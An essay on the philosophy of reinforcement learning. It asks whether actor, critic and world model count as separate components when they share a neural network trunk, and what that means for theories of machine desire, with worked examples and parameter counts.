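# Shared network trunks and the individuation of actor, critic and world model

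## Actors, critics, world models and the roles they are said to realize

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself so that later actions earn more reward. Textbooks usually describe such an agent as having up to three parts: an actor that chooses actions, a critic that estimates how much reward to expect, and a world model that predicts what will happen next. In many current agents, a single neural network performs most of the computation for more than one of these parts, and only a few final layers belong to the actor alone or the critic alone.

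For engineers, sharing layers between the actor, critic and world model is mostly a matter of convenience. But it raises a problem for anyone asking whether an artificial agent could have desires and where in the agent they would be. Some accounts locate desires in the actor, some in the critic, and some also involve the world model. All of them assume that these components are distinct, which is doubtful when they share most of their layers.

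### States, rewards and values

At each time step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, which is a single number. The policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The transition model $p(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that the next state will be $s'$. The agent's task is to collect a large return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

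$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives two steps later counts 0.81 times as much as an immediate one.

The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better or worse an action is than what the agent does on average in that state.

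Reward and value are easy to confuse. Haas (2022), in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, distinguishes them using the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding, while grinding the beans is not rewarding but has a high expected value because it is a necessary step towards drinking the coffee.

A toy world from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) serves as a numerical example. Three squares stand in a column, with an exit at each end. Leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move, including leaving by the top, gives 0. In every square, the agent moves up or down with equal probability, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

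| Square | $V$ | $Q$ (down) | $Q$ (up) | Advantage of down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.170 | 0.340 | 0.000 | +0.170 |
| Middle | 0.378 | 0.603 | 0.153 | +0.225 |
| Bottom | 0.670 | 1.000 | 0.340 | +0.330 |

Neither move from the middle square gives an immediate reward, but moving down has about four times the value of moving up. The values also depend on the policy, and they rise to 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for an agent that always moves down.

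### How a critic trains an actor, and what a world model adds

Agents do not start with such a table. They have to estimate it from experience, and an actor-critic agent does so while it is still improving its policy. After each step it computes the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

which is the reward just received, plus the discounted estimate for the new state, minus the estimate for the old one. Haas borrows an illustration from weather forecasting. If Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60%, a forecaster can already lower the Monday figure, without waiting for Saturday.

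The error $\delta$ has two uses. It moves the critic's estimate $V(s)$ toward $r + \gamma V(s')$. It also trains the actor, by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a|s).$$

Here $\theta$ are the actor's parameters and $\eta$ is a step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a|s)$ points in the direction in $\theta$ that most quickly raises the probability of the action just taken. A positive error therefore makes that action more likely next time, and a negative error makes it less likely.

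When the coin-flipping agent steps down from the middle square, the values in the table give $\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.670 - 0.378 = 0.225$. Suppose the probability of choosing "down" in that square is the logistic function of one number, the strength of the preference for "down" over "up". With a step size of 1, a single update then raises that probability from 50% to about 53%. The agent received no reward on that step, so the update relied on the critic's estimates instead.

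Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, described how a critic whose estimates all start at zero can learn useful ones. In the column world, the first error occurs when the agent happens to leave by the bottom exit. That error is 1, and it raises the estimate for the bottom square. After that, moving from the middle square to the bottom one produces a positive error, which raises the estimate for the middle square, and so on up the column. The actor responds only to immediate feedback, but it learns a policy suited to the long run.

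In Barto's network, the actor and the critic receive the same inputs, use almost the same learning rule and respond to the same error. But each has its own connection weights, and the system learns nothing else, so the two share nothing that is learned. They could share something learned only once networks began to learn the inputs too.

A world model is a learned version of the transition model, often with a prediction of reward attached. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) describes two uses for a world model, planning and imagined practice. In planning, an agent in the middle square can run its model on both actions, find that "down" leads to the bottom square and "up" to the top one, compare $0.9 \times 0.670$ with $0.9 \times 0.170$, and move down. In imagined practice, the model generates a step that never took place (middle square,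 down, reward 0, bottom square), and the agent applies the usual update as if the step were real. Both uses reduce the need for real experience, which Murphy points out can be expensive to collect.

### One trunk, several heads

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers $x$ and computes a new list,

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b),$$

where $W$ is a grid of weights, $b$ is a list of offsets and $\sigma$ is a simple fixed function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters. They stay the same from one input to the next, and only training changes them. The numbers in $h$ are activations, and the network computes them afresh for every input. Two computations can use the same parameters at different times on different inputs, or they can read the very same activations at the same moment. Both count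 as sharing, but the second is a good deal more intimate.

An agent with a shared trunk has this form:

$$z = \phi(o), \qquad \pi(\cdot|o) = f(z), \qquad V(o) = v(z), \qquad \hat{z}' = g(z,a).$$

The observation $o$ might be one frame of a video game. The trunk $\phi$ turns it into a list of activations $z$, which three heads take as input. The head $f$ produces the action probabilities, $v$ produces a value estimate, and $g$ uses $z$ and an action to predict the next internal state. Many agents have only the first two heads.

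Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, write the actor and critic in this way, and label the trunk's parameters $\eta$, the actor head's $\omega$ and the critic head's $\xi$. They define the actor's parameters as $(\omega, \eta)$ and the critic's as $(\xi, \eta)$, so both include $\eta$. In the alternative design, which they call decoupled, the actor and critic have separate trunks.

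The heads can be tiny. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) describes agents that play Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated video games. Each agent has a large image-processing trunk that ends in 256 activations. A value head on top of it has 257 parameters, one weight for each activation and one offset.

Current agents use both shared and separate trunks for the actor and critic, sometimes in the same paper. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* uses a shared trunk for the Procgen games and separate trunks for its continuous-control tasks. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) calls the shared representation typical of actor-critic systems but avoids it, on the grounds that predicting return takes fine detail about the particular task, and a policy built on such detail generalizes badly to new tasks. So the label "actor-critic" does not specify how much an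 agent's actor and critic share.

### Roles and realizers

"Actor", "critic" and "world model" are names for jobs. Philosophers of mind distinguish a job, or role, from its realizer. A role is a pattern of causes and effects, and a realizer is the state or mechanism that occupies the role in a particular system. Wilson and Craver (2006), in *Realization*, compare the role to a post in an organization, such as manager, and the realizer to the person who holds it. Their other example is a mousetrap, which is anything that takes in live or unconfined mice and delivers dead or confined ones. A spring-loaded bar, a cage and a pit can all do this.

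Functionalism holds that something is a belief or a desire because of its role, whatever it is made of. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin mentions the standard example that part of the function of desires is to combine with beliefs to cause motivation to act. If functionalism is right, something made of silicon could in principle play such a role, and it makes sense to look for it in an artificial agent.

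A realizer in this sense is a selection of parts. Wilson and Craver use the example of the sodium channel, a protein in the membrane of nerve cells that opens when the voltage across the membrane changes. A biologist explains the opening by citing the rotation of certain electrically charged helices, and leaves out the parts that let sodium through in preference to other ions or that later shut the channel down. Each activity of the molecule calls for its own selection. Whether two selections overlap is an empirical question, for a network as well as for the molecule.

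A component in a diagram is different from a component in a running system. A box labeled "critic" shows that something in the system evaluates, but it doesn't show which part does so or whether that part does anything else. Wilson and Craver note that detractors call this style of explanation "boxology". To find the component itself, scientists remove or stimulate a part and observe how the whole system's behavior changes, or they have the system perform a task and observe its parts. Barto similarly warned that the actor-critic diagram, which he called an abstract system, can mislead "if it is taken too literally". He thought an animal probably contains many actor-critic subsystems, only some of which directly control its movements.

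Shared trunks make the diagram even harder to read. The box marked "critic" could stand for the head $v$ alone, or for the trunk and head together. The actor and critic share no parameters on the first reading and nearly all of them on the second. Program code does not help much, since a programmer can give the name "critic" to whichever block is convenient. The critic's role is a better guide. A critic is supposed to estimate future reward from a situation, but a head with 257 parameters receives only the 256 numbers that the trunk computes from that situation.

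### Why the number of components matters for desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) surveys several theories of what a desire is. Three of them bear on agents of this kind.

- On an action-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The encyclopedia calls this the most widely held view.
- On a pleasure-based theory, it is to be disposed to take pleasure when the thing seems to be so, and displeasure when it seems not to be.
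- On a learning-based or reward-based theory, it is to use representations of the thing to drive reward-based learning.

These definitions pick out different things in an actor-critic agent. The action-based theory picks out the actor, and probably the world model too, since the definition mentions beliefs about what actions will bring about. The pleasure-based theory doesn't clearly pick out anything. The critic comes closest because it registers how well things are going, but an estimate of future reward need not involve any feeling, and Barto explicitly says that reinforcement feedback need not involve pleasure or pain. The reward-based theory picks out whatever produces the learning signal, which here is the reward together with the critic's estimates.

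The best-known reward-based theory comes from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, who built it on the neuroscience of dopamine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder and the philosopher Carolyn Morillo agree that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of the action and pleasure that go with desire. Morillo takes the system's activity to be pleasure itself, while Schroeder takes it to be a learning signal that has pleasure as one of its effects. Part of the evidence for Schroeder's view is that rats that had lost their reward systems could still take pleasure in tastes. This counts against Morillo because it indicates that pleasure and the learning signal have different realizers, even though they normally occur together. The dispute is therefore partly about how many components there are.

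Tan's (2019) Brown University thesis, *Can machines have desires?*, applies Schroeder's theory to machines. Tan argues that to desire something is to treat it as a reward, and that to treat it as a reward is to produce a learning signal in response to it. On this view, dispositions to act and to feel pleasure are only effects of desire. One of Tan's arguments uses Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that cannot move but delight in sunshine and despair at clouds. They seem to find some weather rewarding although they have no behavior for the reward to strengthen. Tan concludes that actor-critic systems can plausibly have desires, provided their internal states represent things in virtue of their functions.

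Tan's argument depends on distinguishing what makes up a desire from what the desire merely causes. This is easy in an agent with two networks, where the critic and its error belong to the desire and the actor belongs to its effects. In an agent with one trunk, largely the same layers support the learning signal and produce the action. A defender of Tan could reply that the error $\delta$ is still a separate calculation, made from a reward and two value estimates, and that the desire belongs there. But the trunk produces those estimates, along with the representation of whatever the agent is supposed to desire. The other two theories face the same problem, because asking whether the actor or the critic realizes a desire presupposes that the two are separate.

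For any particular agent, then, the question is how many realizers the roles of choosing, evaluating and predicting have. The realizers may be separate, with no parts in common, or they may be distinct mechanisms that share some parts. There may also be a single realizer with several outputs, in which case "actor" and "critic" name one thing under different descriptions. The answer can differ from pair to pair within one agent, since an actor and a critic may share a trunk while the world model runs on its own network. The parameter lists $(\omega, \eta)$ and $(\xi, \eta)$ show only which numbers each computation uses, so although they look like a plain case of overlap, they don't settle whether 257 of those numbers are enough to make a critic distinct from an actor.

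## The argument that sharing leaves no separate components

A short argument suggests that the actor and critic of an agent with a shared trunk have a single realizer:

1. Two roles have distinct realizers only if distinct mechanisms occupy them.
2. In an agent with a shared trunk, the mechanism that chooses actions and the mechanism that evaluates situations have nearly all their parts in common.
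3. Therefore the two roles do not have distinct realizers.

If the argument is sound, a theory that locates desire in the actor and one that locates it in the critic both place it in the same layers, so the two theories do not conflict for that agent.

The first premise is ambiguous. If "distinct" means "not identical", the premise is hard to deny, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because things that share nearly all their parts may still not be identical. If it means "having no parts in common", the conclusion follows only if sharing nearly all parts is enough, and the premise is doubtful because many ordinary things fail that standard. Two bus routes, for example, can follow the same streets for all but the last half mile and still be two routes. The argument needs a further premise, that mechanisms with nearly all their parts in common count as one mechanism.

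Anyone who defends the second premise by counting parameters assumes that every part matters equally and that the trunk is part of the critic. The trunk might instead supply input to the critic without being part of it, as a camera can supply two programs with the same picture without being part of either.

*Two Views of Realization* (Wilson 2001) distinguishes a system's core realization of a property from its total realization. The core realization is the part of the system that most obviously plays the crucial causal role, and the total realization is the larger state, including the core, that suffices for the property. For a blood pressure of 120/80, the core might be the condition of the heart and arteries, and the total realization is a state of the whole circulatory system. By analogy, the value head could be the core realization of evaluating, and the trunk and head together the total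 realization. The actor and critic would then have entirely separate cores, but their total realizations would overlap almost completely because both include the trunk.

But this doesn't refute the second premise. Wilson points out that what people see as the core depends partly on their questions and background information. And a value head with 257 parameters only computes a weighted sum. If the trunk has already done most of the evaluation, the value head is not much like the camera.

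### Sixteen propositions in one small network

The bridge has a well-known precedent in a debate about human belief. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked what would follow if people stored beliefs the way certain neural networks store information. They argued that everyday psychology treats beliefs as functionally discrete. A person can gain or lose one belief without changing the others, and one belief can be active while another is not. In their example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Everyday psychology treats desires the same way. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. Either desire could lead her to go to the office, and there is usually a fact about which one did.

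Some models of memory have this discreteness built in. In a semantic network, a kind of diagram psychologists have used to model memory, each proposition has its own node, with labeled links to the concepts it involves. A modeler can delete one node without changing the rest of the network, and can easily trace a search to see whether it reached the node for "cats have paws".

For contrast, Ramsey and colleagues trained a neural network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit on 16 propositions. Some were true ("dogs have fur") and some false ("fish have fleas"), and each was coded as a string of ones and zeros. Training stopped once the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then gave the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which were not in its training set. If each unit connects to every unit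 in the next layer, the network has only 73 weights and offsets. Many of them contribute to any one answer, and each helps to store many propositions.

They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus one more, "fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra proposition would add one node. These two networks differed in many places, and no part of the difference represented fish having eggs. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored representation of a particular proposition helped cause an answer. They also noted that indefinitely many networks could store the information that dogs have fur without having any feature in common that could be described in terms of their weights and units.

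The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights everywhere, even after identical training. Better evidence comes from within a single network, where each weight serves many propositions at once.

Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if the best models of human belief meet three conditions, then there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no caloric, the fluid that physicists once identified with heat. The models must spread information widely over their weights, their hidden units must not stand for anything in particular, and their makers must offer them as accounts of thinking itself rather than of the hardware underneath. Ramsey and colleagues did not argue that such models are correct, and they observed that anyone who finds the conclusion absurd could use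 the argument against the models instead.

The antecedent is harder to reject for an artificial agent, because the neural network is the agent rather than a model of it. It is still an empirical question whether the agent's trunk mixes choosing and evaluating as thoroughly as the small network mixed facts about dogs and fish.

### Which replies carry over

Actors and critics differ from beliefs in having separate outputs. All 16 propositions share a single output unit, so only the input determines which proposition is being evaluated. An actor and a critic respond to the same input at the same moment, but each has its own output weights. The actor's output selects an action, while the critic's is used to compute the temporal-difference error $\delta$.

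When an actor and critic share a trunk but have separate heads, one kind of discreteness is trivial, because an engineer can delete the value head without changing the action probabilities. That loss is as clean as Henry's. But the trunk remains, and the engineer might be able to train a new value head on it quickly. If so, the agent is less like Henry than like someone who still knows where the keys are but can no longer say.

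Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, criticized the central inference in Ramsey and colleagues' argument. Even if no discrete part of a network stores a given proposition, the network's representation of that proposition may still have effects. Similarly, the gene for sickle-cell anemia has a distinct role in the development of the organism, but the complex of chemical structures that realizes it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. The same reasoning applies to a critic, which could be a discrete item in the theory of reinforcement learning even if the weights that realize it are tangled with others. Tangled weights therefore don't show that a critic is missing, though they don't show that one is present either.

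Egan's own account of belief is less helpful here because its standard, which may suit belief, is too lenient to distinguish an agent with two components from an agent with one. On this account, everyday psychology requires only that beliefs be internal states with certain contents, causes and effects. Children attribute beliefs competently by age six, and there is no evidence that they have opinions about what realizes those beliefs. Hardly anything could show that an ordinary person lacks beliefs in this sense, short of discovering that Martians were moving the person's body by remote control.

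A dilemma in Bogdan's *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology* leads to a similar conclusion. If everyday psychology requires only that something implement discrete beliefs, neural networks don't threaten it. If it also requires the machinery to be discrete, they may threaten it, but Bogdan finds no good evidence that it requires this. An engineer who defines a critic purely by its role can accept the weaker requirement, but a theory of desire may not be able to. Tan's theory separates a desire from its effects on behavior, so it needs some division in the machinery, or at least in what the machinery does.

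The philosopher Andy Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Stich describes and criticizes this test in *Do True Believers Exist?*. The test does not require finding where each belief is separately stored. For example, someone who sees a car crash and calls for help would not have called without the belief about the crash, but would have called without the belief that cats have fur.

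Stich objects that a person often has a second reason that would support the same conclusion. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, and either belief would show that the butler's alibi is a lie. If Clouseau reached that conclusion through his belief about the train, the test wrongly implies that this belief played no part, because without it he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion.

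Spare reasons are less of a worry for an actor and a critic, since they aren't rival routes to the same output. But applying Clark's test to them means asking whether the agent would have acted differently if its value estimate had been lower, and that question has no definite answer until someone specifies what lowered the estimate. A change in the trunk's activations would probably have changed the action too, but a change in the value head's offset would not.

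In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark goes further and argues that a belief ascription may be true because of the skills of the whole organism, rather than facts about any particular subsystem. The analogous claim about an agent would be that the whole agent evaluates and chooses. That may be right, but anyone who accepts it concedes the point at issue, because they give up on finding desire in one component rather than another.

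Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, gave the most direct response, a counterexample. They took Ramsey and colleagues to assume that when the units and connections behind one representation are active, so is every other representation stored in them. According to Egan, their example is a very simple network in which a single representation, spread across the network, can come or go by itself. Not everyone accepts the example, since it is open to question whether the same features of the network are both discrete and spread out. If the example works, it applies directly to shared trunks, because it shows that two functions can use the same parts without having to operate together.

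Ramsey and colleagues had already conceded that a network might store propositions discretely in some way nobody had noticed, and that this would seriously undermine their argument. They thought their critics had to show that such storage was likely. Researchers can examine every weight and activation in an artificial agent, so they have less reason to settle the matter by deciding who bears the burden of proof.

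### Overlap, identity, inseparability and lack of specialization

The argument from sharing runs together four claims that can come apart.

- **Overlap:** the realizers have some parts in common.
- **Identity:** the realizers are the same mechanism.
- **Inseparability:** nobody can change one realizer's contribution without changing the other's.
- **Lack of specialization:** no part of what they share serves one role more than the other.

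A toy trunk with two activations, $z_1$ and $z_2$, shows the differences. One head computes the agent's preference for moving down, and the other computes a value estimate.

| Agent | Preference for down | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | $z_1$ | $z_2$ |
| B | $z_1 + z_2$ | $z_1 - z_2$ |
| C | $z_1 + z_2$ | $2(z_1 + z_2)$ |

Suppose the same earlier layers produce both activations in all three agents, so all three have overlap. In agent A, the last layer of the trunk is fully specialized. In agent B, both activations matter equally to both outputs, so inspecting them one at a time would reveal no specialization. The outputs are still separable, because raising both activations by 0.1 raises the preference by 0.2 and leaves the value estimate unchanged, while raising $z_1$ by 0.1 and lowering $z_2$ by 0.1 raises the value estimate by 0.2 and leaves the preference unchanged. The specialized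 items in B are the sum and the difference of the activations, which is the sort of hidden discreteness that Ramsey and colleagues conceded was possible.

Agent C is the best candidate for a single realizer with two outputs. Its value estimate is always twice its preference, so no change to the trunk can move one without the other. Even in this case, inseparability doesn't prove identity. Gears link a clock's hour and minute hands so that neither turns without the other, but the clock still has two hands. The reason to say agent C has one realizer is that both outputs express the same quantity on different scales.

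The second premise of the argument establishes overlap, but the conclusion claims identity. The small network of dogs and fish is evidence for lack of specialization, and perhaps for inseparability. Without further argument, none of these three relations (overlap, lack of specialization or inseparability) establishes identity.

### How accounts of realization treat overlap

Philosophers who define realization in terms of causal powers have an easy way to handle a mechanism that does several jobs. According to the subset view, a realized property has some of its realizer's powers and no others. White (2018), in *The Realization of Qualia, Persons, and Artifacts*, gives a version due to the philosopher Lenny Clapp. If $p$ and $q$ are the sets of powers that make up $P$ and $Q$, then

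$$P \text{ realizes } Q \quad\text{if and only if}\quad q \subset p.$$

Let $P$ be the property of having a certain trunk with both heads attached. Its powers include turning observations into action probabilities and turning observations into value estimates. Choosing has the first power and evaluating has the second. These are different subsets of $P$'s powers, so choosing and evaluating are different properties even though $P$ realizes both. On this view, a realizer normally has more powers than each property it realizes.

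But the definition doesn't work for counting realizers, because the trunk with both heads realizes choosing, as do the trunk with only the actor head and the entire robot. A natural repair is to count only the smallest mechanism with the necessary powers. The realizers are then the trunk with the actor head and the trunk with the value head, which overlap but are not identical. But this repair would give the same result for almost any two outputs.

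The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's version of the subset view covers causes as well as effects. The realized property's effects are among those of its realizer, and whatever can cause the realizer can also cause the realized property. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this doesn't guarantee, as Shoemaker wanted, that anything with the realizer also has the realized property. Causes also matter for a practical reason. A value head that received random numbers would still output a number for the agent to use in computing $\delta$, so it would have a critic's effects without estimating anything about the agent's situation.

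Parts can also have powers unlike those of the whole. White discusses the philosopher Carl Gillett's example of a diamond, which is hard because of how its atoms bond, although no single atom can scratch glass. The same bonds also help make diamond an excellent conductor of heat, but a diamond doesn't have separate components for hardness and conductivity. Accounts of realization therefore allow one mechanism to fill more than one role, but they don't justify inferring two components from two roles.

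### Entangled networks and discrete models

Neuroscientists faced a version of this problem before engineers did. Weiskopf (2016), in *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints*, discusses cases where a good psychological model has several separate parts but the brain regions behind them overlap. Weiskopf calls these overlapping regions entangled realizers. One review of 35 brain-imaging studies found that the average task recruited 3.3 regions of the cortex, and the average region took part in 3.4 tasks. A later analysis of more than 1,100 tasks found that brain networks tend to reuse the same regions but connect them differently.

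Entanglement threatens the psychological model for much the same reason that a shared trunk threatens the actor-critic diagram. If two things are distinct, it should be possible to change one without changing the other, but a single intervention on a shared region may affect two psychological systems at once. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack has proposed that if scientists can't tell two psychological processes apart with brain imaging, but can tell both from a third, they should reconsider the distinction between the first two. A survey using this approach found that task switching was hard to tell from response selection and from response inhibition.

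Weiskopf rejects the assumption that a system has only one causal structure, and instead uses the philosopher John Campbell's idea of a control variable. Like a knob on a control panel, a control variable can be adjusted systematically, and adjusting it makes a large, predictable difference to one particular outcome. If experiments that vary people's tasks and inputs show that the parts of a psychological model are control variables, those parts are real, even if no intervention on a single brain region targets one of them alone. The neural model can have its own control variables and be equally real.

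The idea also applies to artificial agents. In the column of three squares from the previous section, an agent that has learned always to move down has values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If an experimenter doubles the reward at the bottom exit, the correct values double to 1.62, 1.8 and 2, but moving down is still the best choice. If the agent's estimates follow the reward after further training and its policy stays the same, the experimenter can use the size of the reward to change the agent's evaluations without changing its policy. The critic then has some claim to be real at that level of description, whatever happened to the weights in the trunk.

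The same brain regions can connect in different patterns for different tasks, and Weiskopf relies partly on this to explain how overlapping networks do different things. A simple feedforward trunk lacks this flexibility. It computes one list of activations for each observation, and both heads use that list at the same time.

Bantegnie (2017), in a commentary on Weiskopf's paper, thinks the conflict is smaller than Weiskopf supposes. Someone who explains the mind by its mechanisms can accept that one network performs two functions, provided that distinct activities of its parts explain them. Researchers can look for such activities in a shared trunk, and agents A and B have them while agent C doesn't. Counting components is harder under Weiskopf's pluralism. If a critic is a separate component in one accurate model and not in another, anyone proposing a theory of desire has to specify which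 model it is about.

### What a criterion has to do

An individuation criterion is useful only if it can return "two components" for an agent with entirely separate networks and "one component" for something like agent C. Egan's lenient standard for belief would fail this requirement, and so would some tests that look much stricter. Suppose a test asks only whether *some* change to the trunk's activations would alter the value estimate without altering the actor's output. Take a trunk with 256 activations, an actor head that computes 15 action preferences as weighted sums, and a value head that computes one more. At least 241 independent directions of change leave all 15 preferences the same. At least one of these directions will change the value estimate unless the value head's weights are an exact linear combination of the actor head's weights, which is very unlikely in a trained network.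 So this test nearly always returns "two", and it would do the same for most other heads attached to the trunk.

A criterion also shouldn't count every output as a component. If an engineer adds a head that reports the value estimate in cents instead of dollars, the agent hasn't gained a second critic. White raises a similar problem for definitions of realization that let any condition count as a function, since everything would then perform the function of being such that $2 + 2 = 4$. White suggests admitting only functions that figure in some type of scientific explanation. For an agent, that would mean counting an output only if it helps to explain how the agent acts, learns or plans, which the head that reports in cents doesn't. One awkward result is that a critic might stop being a component after training, because many agents use the value head only in training.

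Finally, the verdict shouldn't depend on how someone wrote the code. Two separate networks with 128 units per layer perform the same computation as one network with 256 units per layer if every weight between the two halves is fixed at zero. A programmer can store the agent either way. Ramsey and colleagues discuss a similar case, a word processor that scatters the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory. It may be hard to say where the sentence is, but someone who knew the system well enough could erase it and leave every other sentence intact.

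## Step one: map what is shared when the agent runs

The search for components can begin without an experiment, because anyone who has the trained network can draw its dependency graph. This graph has a node for each quantity the agent computes and an arrow from each quantity to whatever the agent computes directly from it. The quantities upstream of an output, such as the value estimate, are those reached by following the arrows backwards from it to the observation. Repeating this for the action probabilities and the predicted next state shows which quantities are upstream of one output, of two, or of all three.

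The graph describes a running agent with fixed parameters. Connections that exist only during training belong on a separate graph. For example, the critic's error changes the actor's parameters during training.

### Shared parameters, shared activations and one-way dependence

The difference between sharing parameters and sharing activations matters for reading the graph, and so does a third kind of connection, one-way dependence.

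- **Shared parameters:** the two value estimates in the temporal-difference error $\delta$ are connected in this way. Altering a weight can change both estimates, but a glitch in the activations for one square leaves the other estimate alone.
- **Shared activations:** a single glitch in the activations can reach both outputs.
- **One-way dependence:** one computation takes the other's result as input, and nothing flows back. When an agent in the middle square runs its world model on "up" and "down" before moving, its choice depends on the predictions, but neither prediction depends on the choice.

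The graph should show individual units and omit any connection whose weight is fixed at zero, so that the graph doesn't depend on how a programmer stored the network.

### Counting the parameters

Take an agent with 64 input numbers, two trunk layers of 256 units, a policy head for four actions and a value head. Each unit has one weight for every number it receives, plus an offset.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters | Upstream of |
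|---|---|---|---|
| First trunk layer | 64 × 256 + 256 | 16,640 | Both outputs |
| Second trunk layer | 256 × 256 + 256 | 65,792 | Both outputs |
| Policy head | 256 × 4 + 4 | 1,028 | Action probabilities |
| Value head | 256 × 1 + 1 | 257 | Value estimate |

The actor and critic share the trunk, which has 82,432 of the 83,717 parameters, or about 98.5%. The agent must therefore have learned any separation between the two that exists before the heads.

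The percentage doesn't show whether the agent learned such a separation. It was already 98.5% before training, when the weights were random and the network could neither choose nor evaluate. It also depends heavily on where the engineer made the network branch. If each head gets one private hidden layer of 256 units, the agent has 215,301 parameters and the shared portion falls to 38%, even though the trunk stays the same size.

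A simple count also includes unused connections. Fixing 33,408 of this agent's weights at zero would turn it into the two separate 128-unit networks from the previous section. Counting layer by layer would still give 98.5%, while the unit-level graph would show that the actor and critic have no units in common. Training seldom produces weights of exactly zero, though, so in an ordinary trained trunk nearly every unit has some route to both heads, and the graph doesn't show how much passes along it.

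### Agents with an actor and a critic

Agents with fully separate networks have the simplest graph. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a training method that limits how much the agent gains from moving its policy far in one update. In the paper's first tests, on seven simulated robotics tasks, the policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units and shared no parameters with the value function. While such an agent runs, its actor and critic share only the observation they receive.

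A policy network may do some evaluating even when it is separate from the value network. In *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers*, the agent's policy and value networks are independent copies of one design, but the policy network has an extra head that estimates the advantage of each action. The agent uses this head only when it updates the policy. Someone who went by the networks' names would miss this second evaluator, which sits on the actor's trunk.

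The standard shared design comes from A3C, a method that trains one agent from many copies playing in parallel. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) typically used a single image-processing network with one output for the policy and one for the value, and shared every layer before the outputs. They write the parameters of the policy and the value function separately, as $\theta$ and $\theta_v$, but explain that this is only for generality and that in practice they always shared some. Separate symbols in a paper therefore don't establish that the networks are separate, which has to be checked in the computation graph.

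Schulman and colleagues used the A3C policy architecture for their Atari experiments. They criticized TRPO, an earlier method, partly because it was incompatible with sharing parameters between the policy and the value function. PPO allows this sharing, so some PPO agents share parameters between the two and others keep them separate.

Shared trunks also affect what researchers can measure. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares agents at one late layer, chosen because it comes just before action selection. In the PPO and A2C agents (A2C is a close relative of A3C), this is also the last layer before the value head, so measurements there reflect the critic as much as the actor.

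### AlphaGo's two networks and AlphaGo Zero's one

DeepMind built Go programs both with and without a shared trunk, so the two designs can be compared. AlphaGo, which defeated Lee Sedol in 2016, had one network to propose moves (the policy network) and another to evaluate positions (the value network). For the version that had beaten the European champion a few months earlier, DeepMind trained the policy network on human experts' moves and then by reinforcement learning, and trained the value network to predict the winner of games the policy network played against itself.

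AlphaGo Zero uses a single network to turn a board position into both move probabilities $p$ and an estimate $v$ of who will win. Google DeepMind (2017) said it combined the two in one network to train and evaluate the program more efficiently.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the effect of combining the policy and value networks. They trained four versions on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games with the same loss. Two had separate policy and value networks, and two had a combined network. Within each pair, one used AlphaGo's older type of layer and the other used residual blocks, which add their result to their input. The team then gave every version the same search procedure and five seconds per move.

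Combining the networks slightly reduced their accuracy at predicting professional players' moves. But it also reduced the error in predicting who won professional games, and it raised playing strength by about 600 Elo points, enough to win about 97% of games. Changing the layer type added about another 600 points.

Silver and colleagues attributed part of the gain to faster computation, but more of it to training one network for both jobs, which pushes it toward "a common representation that supports multiple use cases". Both effects could raise the strength figures, because a faster network gets more search done in five seconds. The lower value error is better evidence for the common representation, since it was measured without search. The loss in move accuracy is harder to interpret, because the networks had learned from AlphaGo Zero's games, and a network can choose good moves without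 predicting human ones.

The search procedure needs only $p$ and $v$, whether they come from two networks or one. In that sense, both programs have something that proposes moves and something that evaluates positions, so merging the networks changed what performs each role without removing either role.

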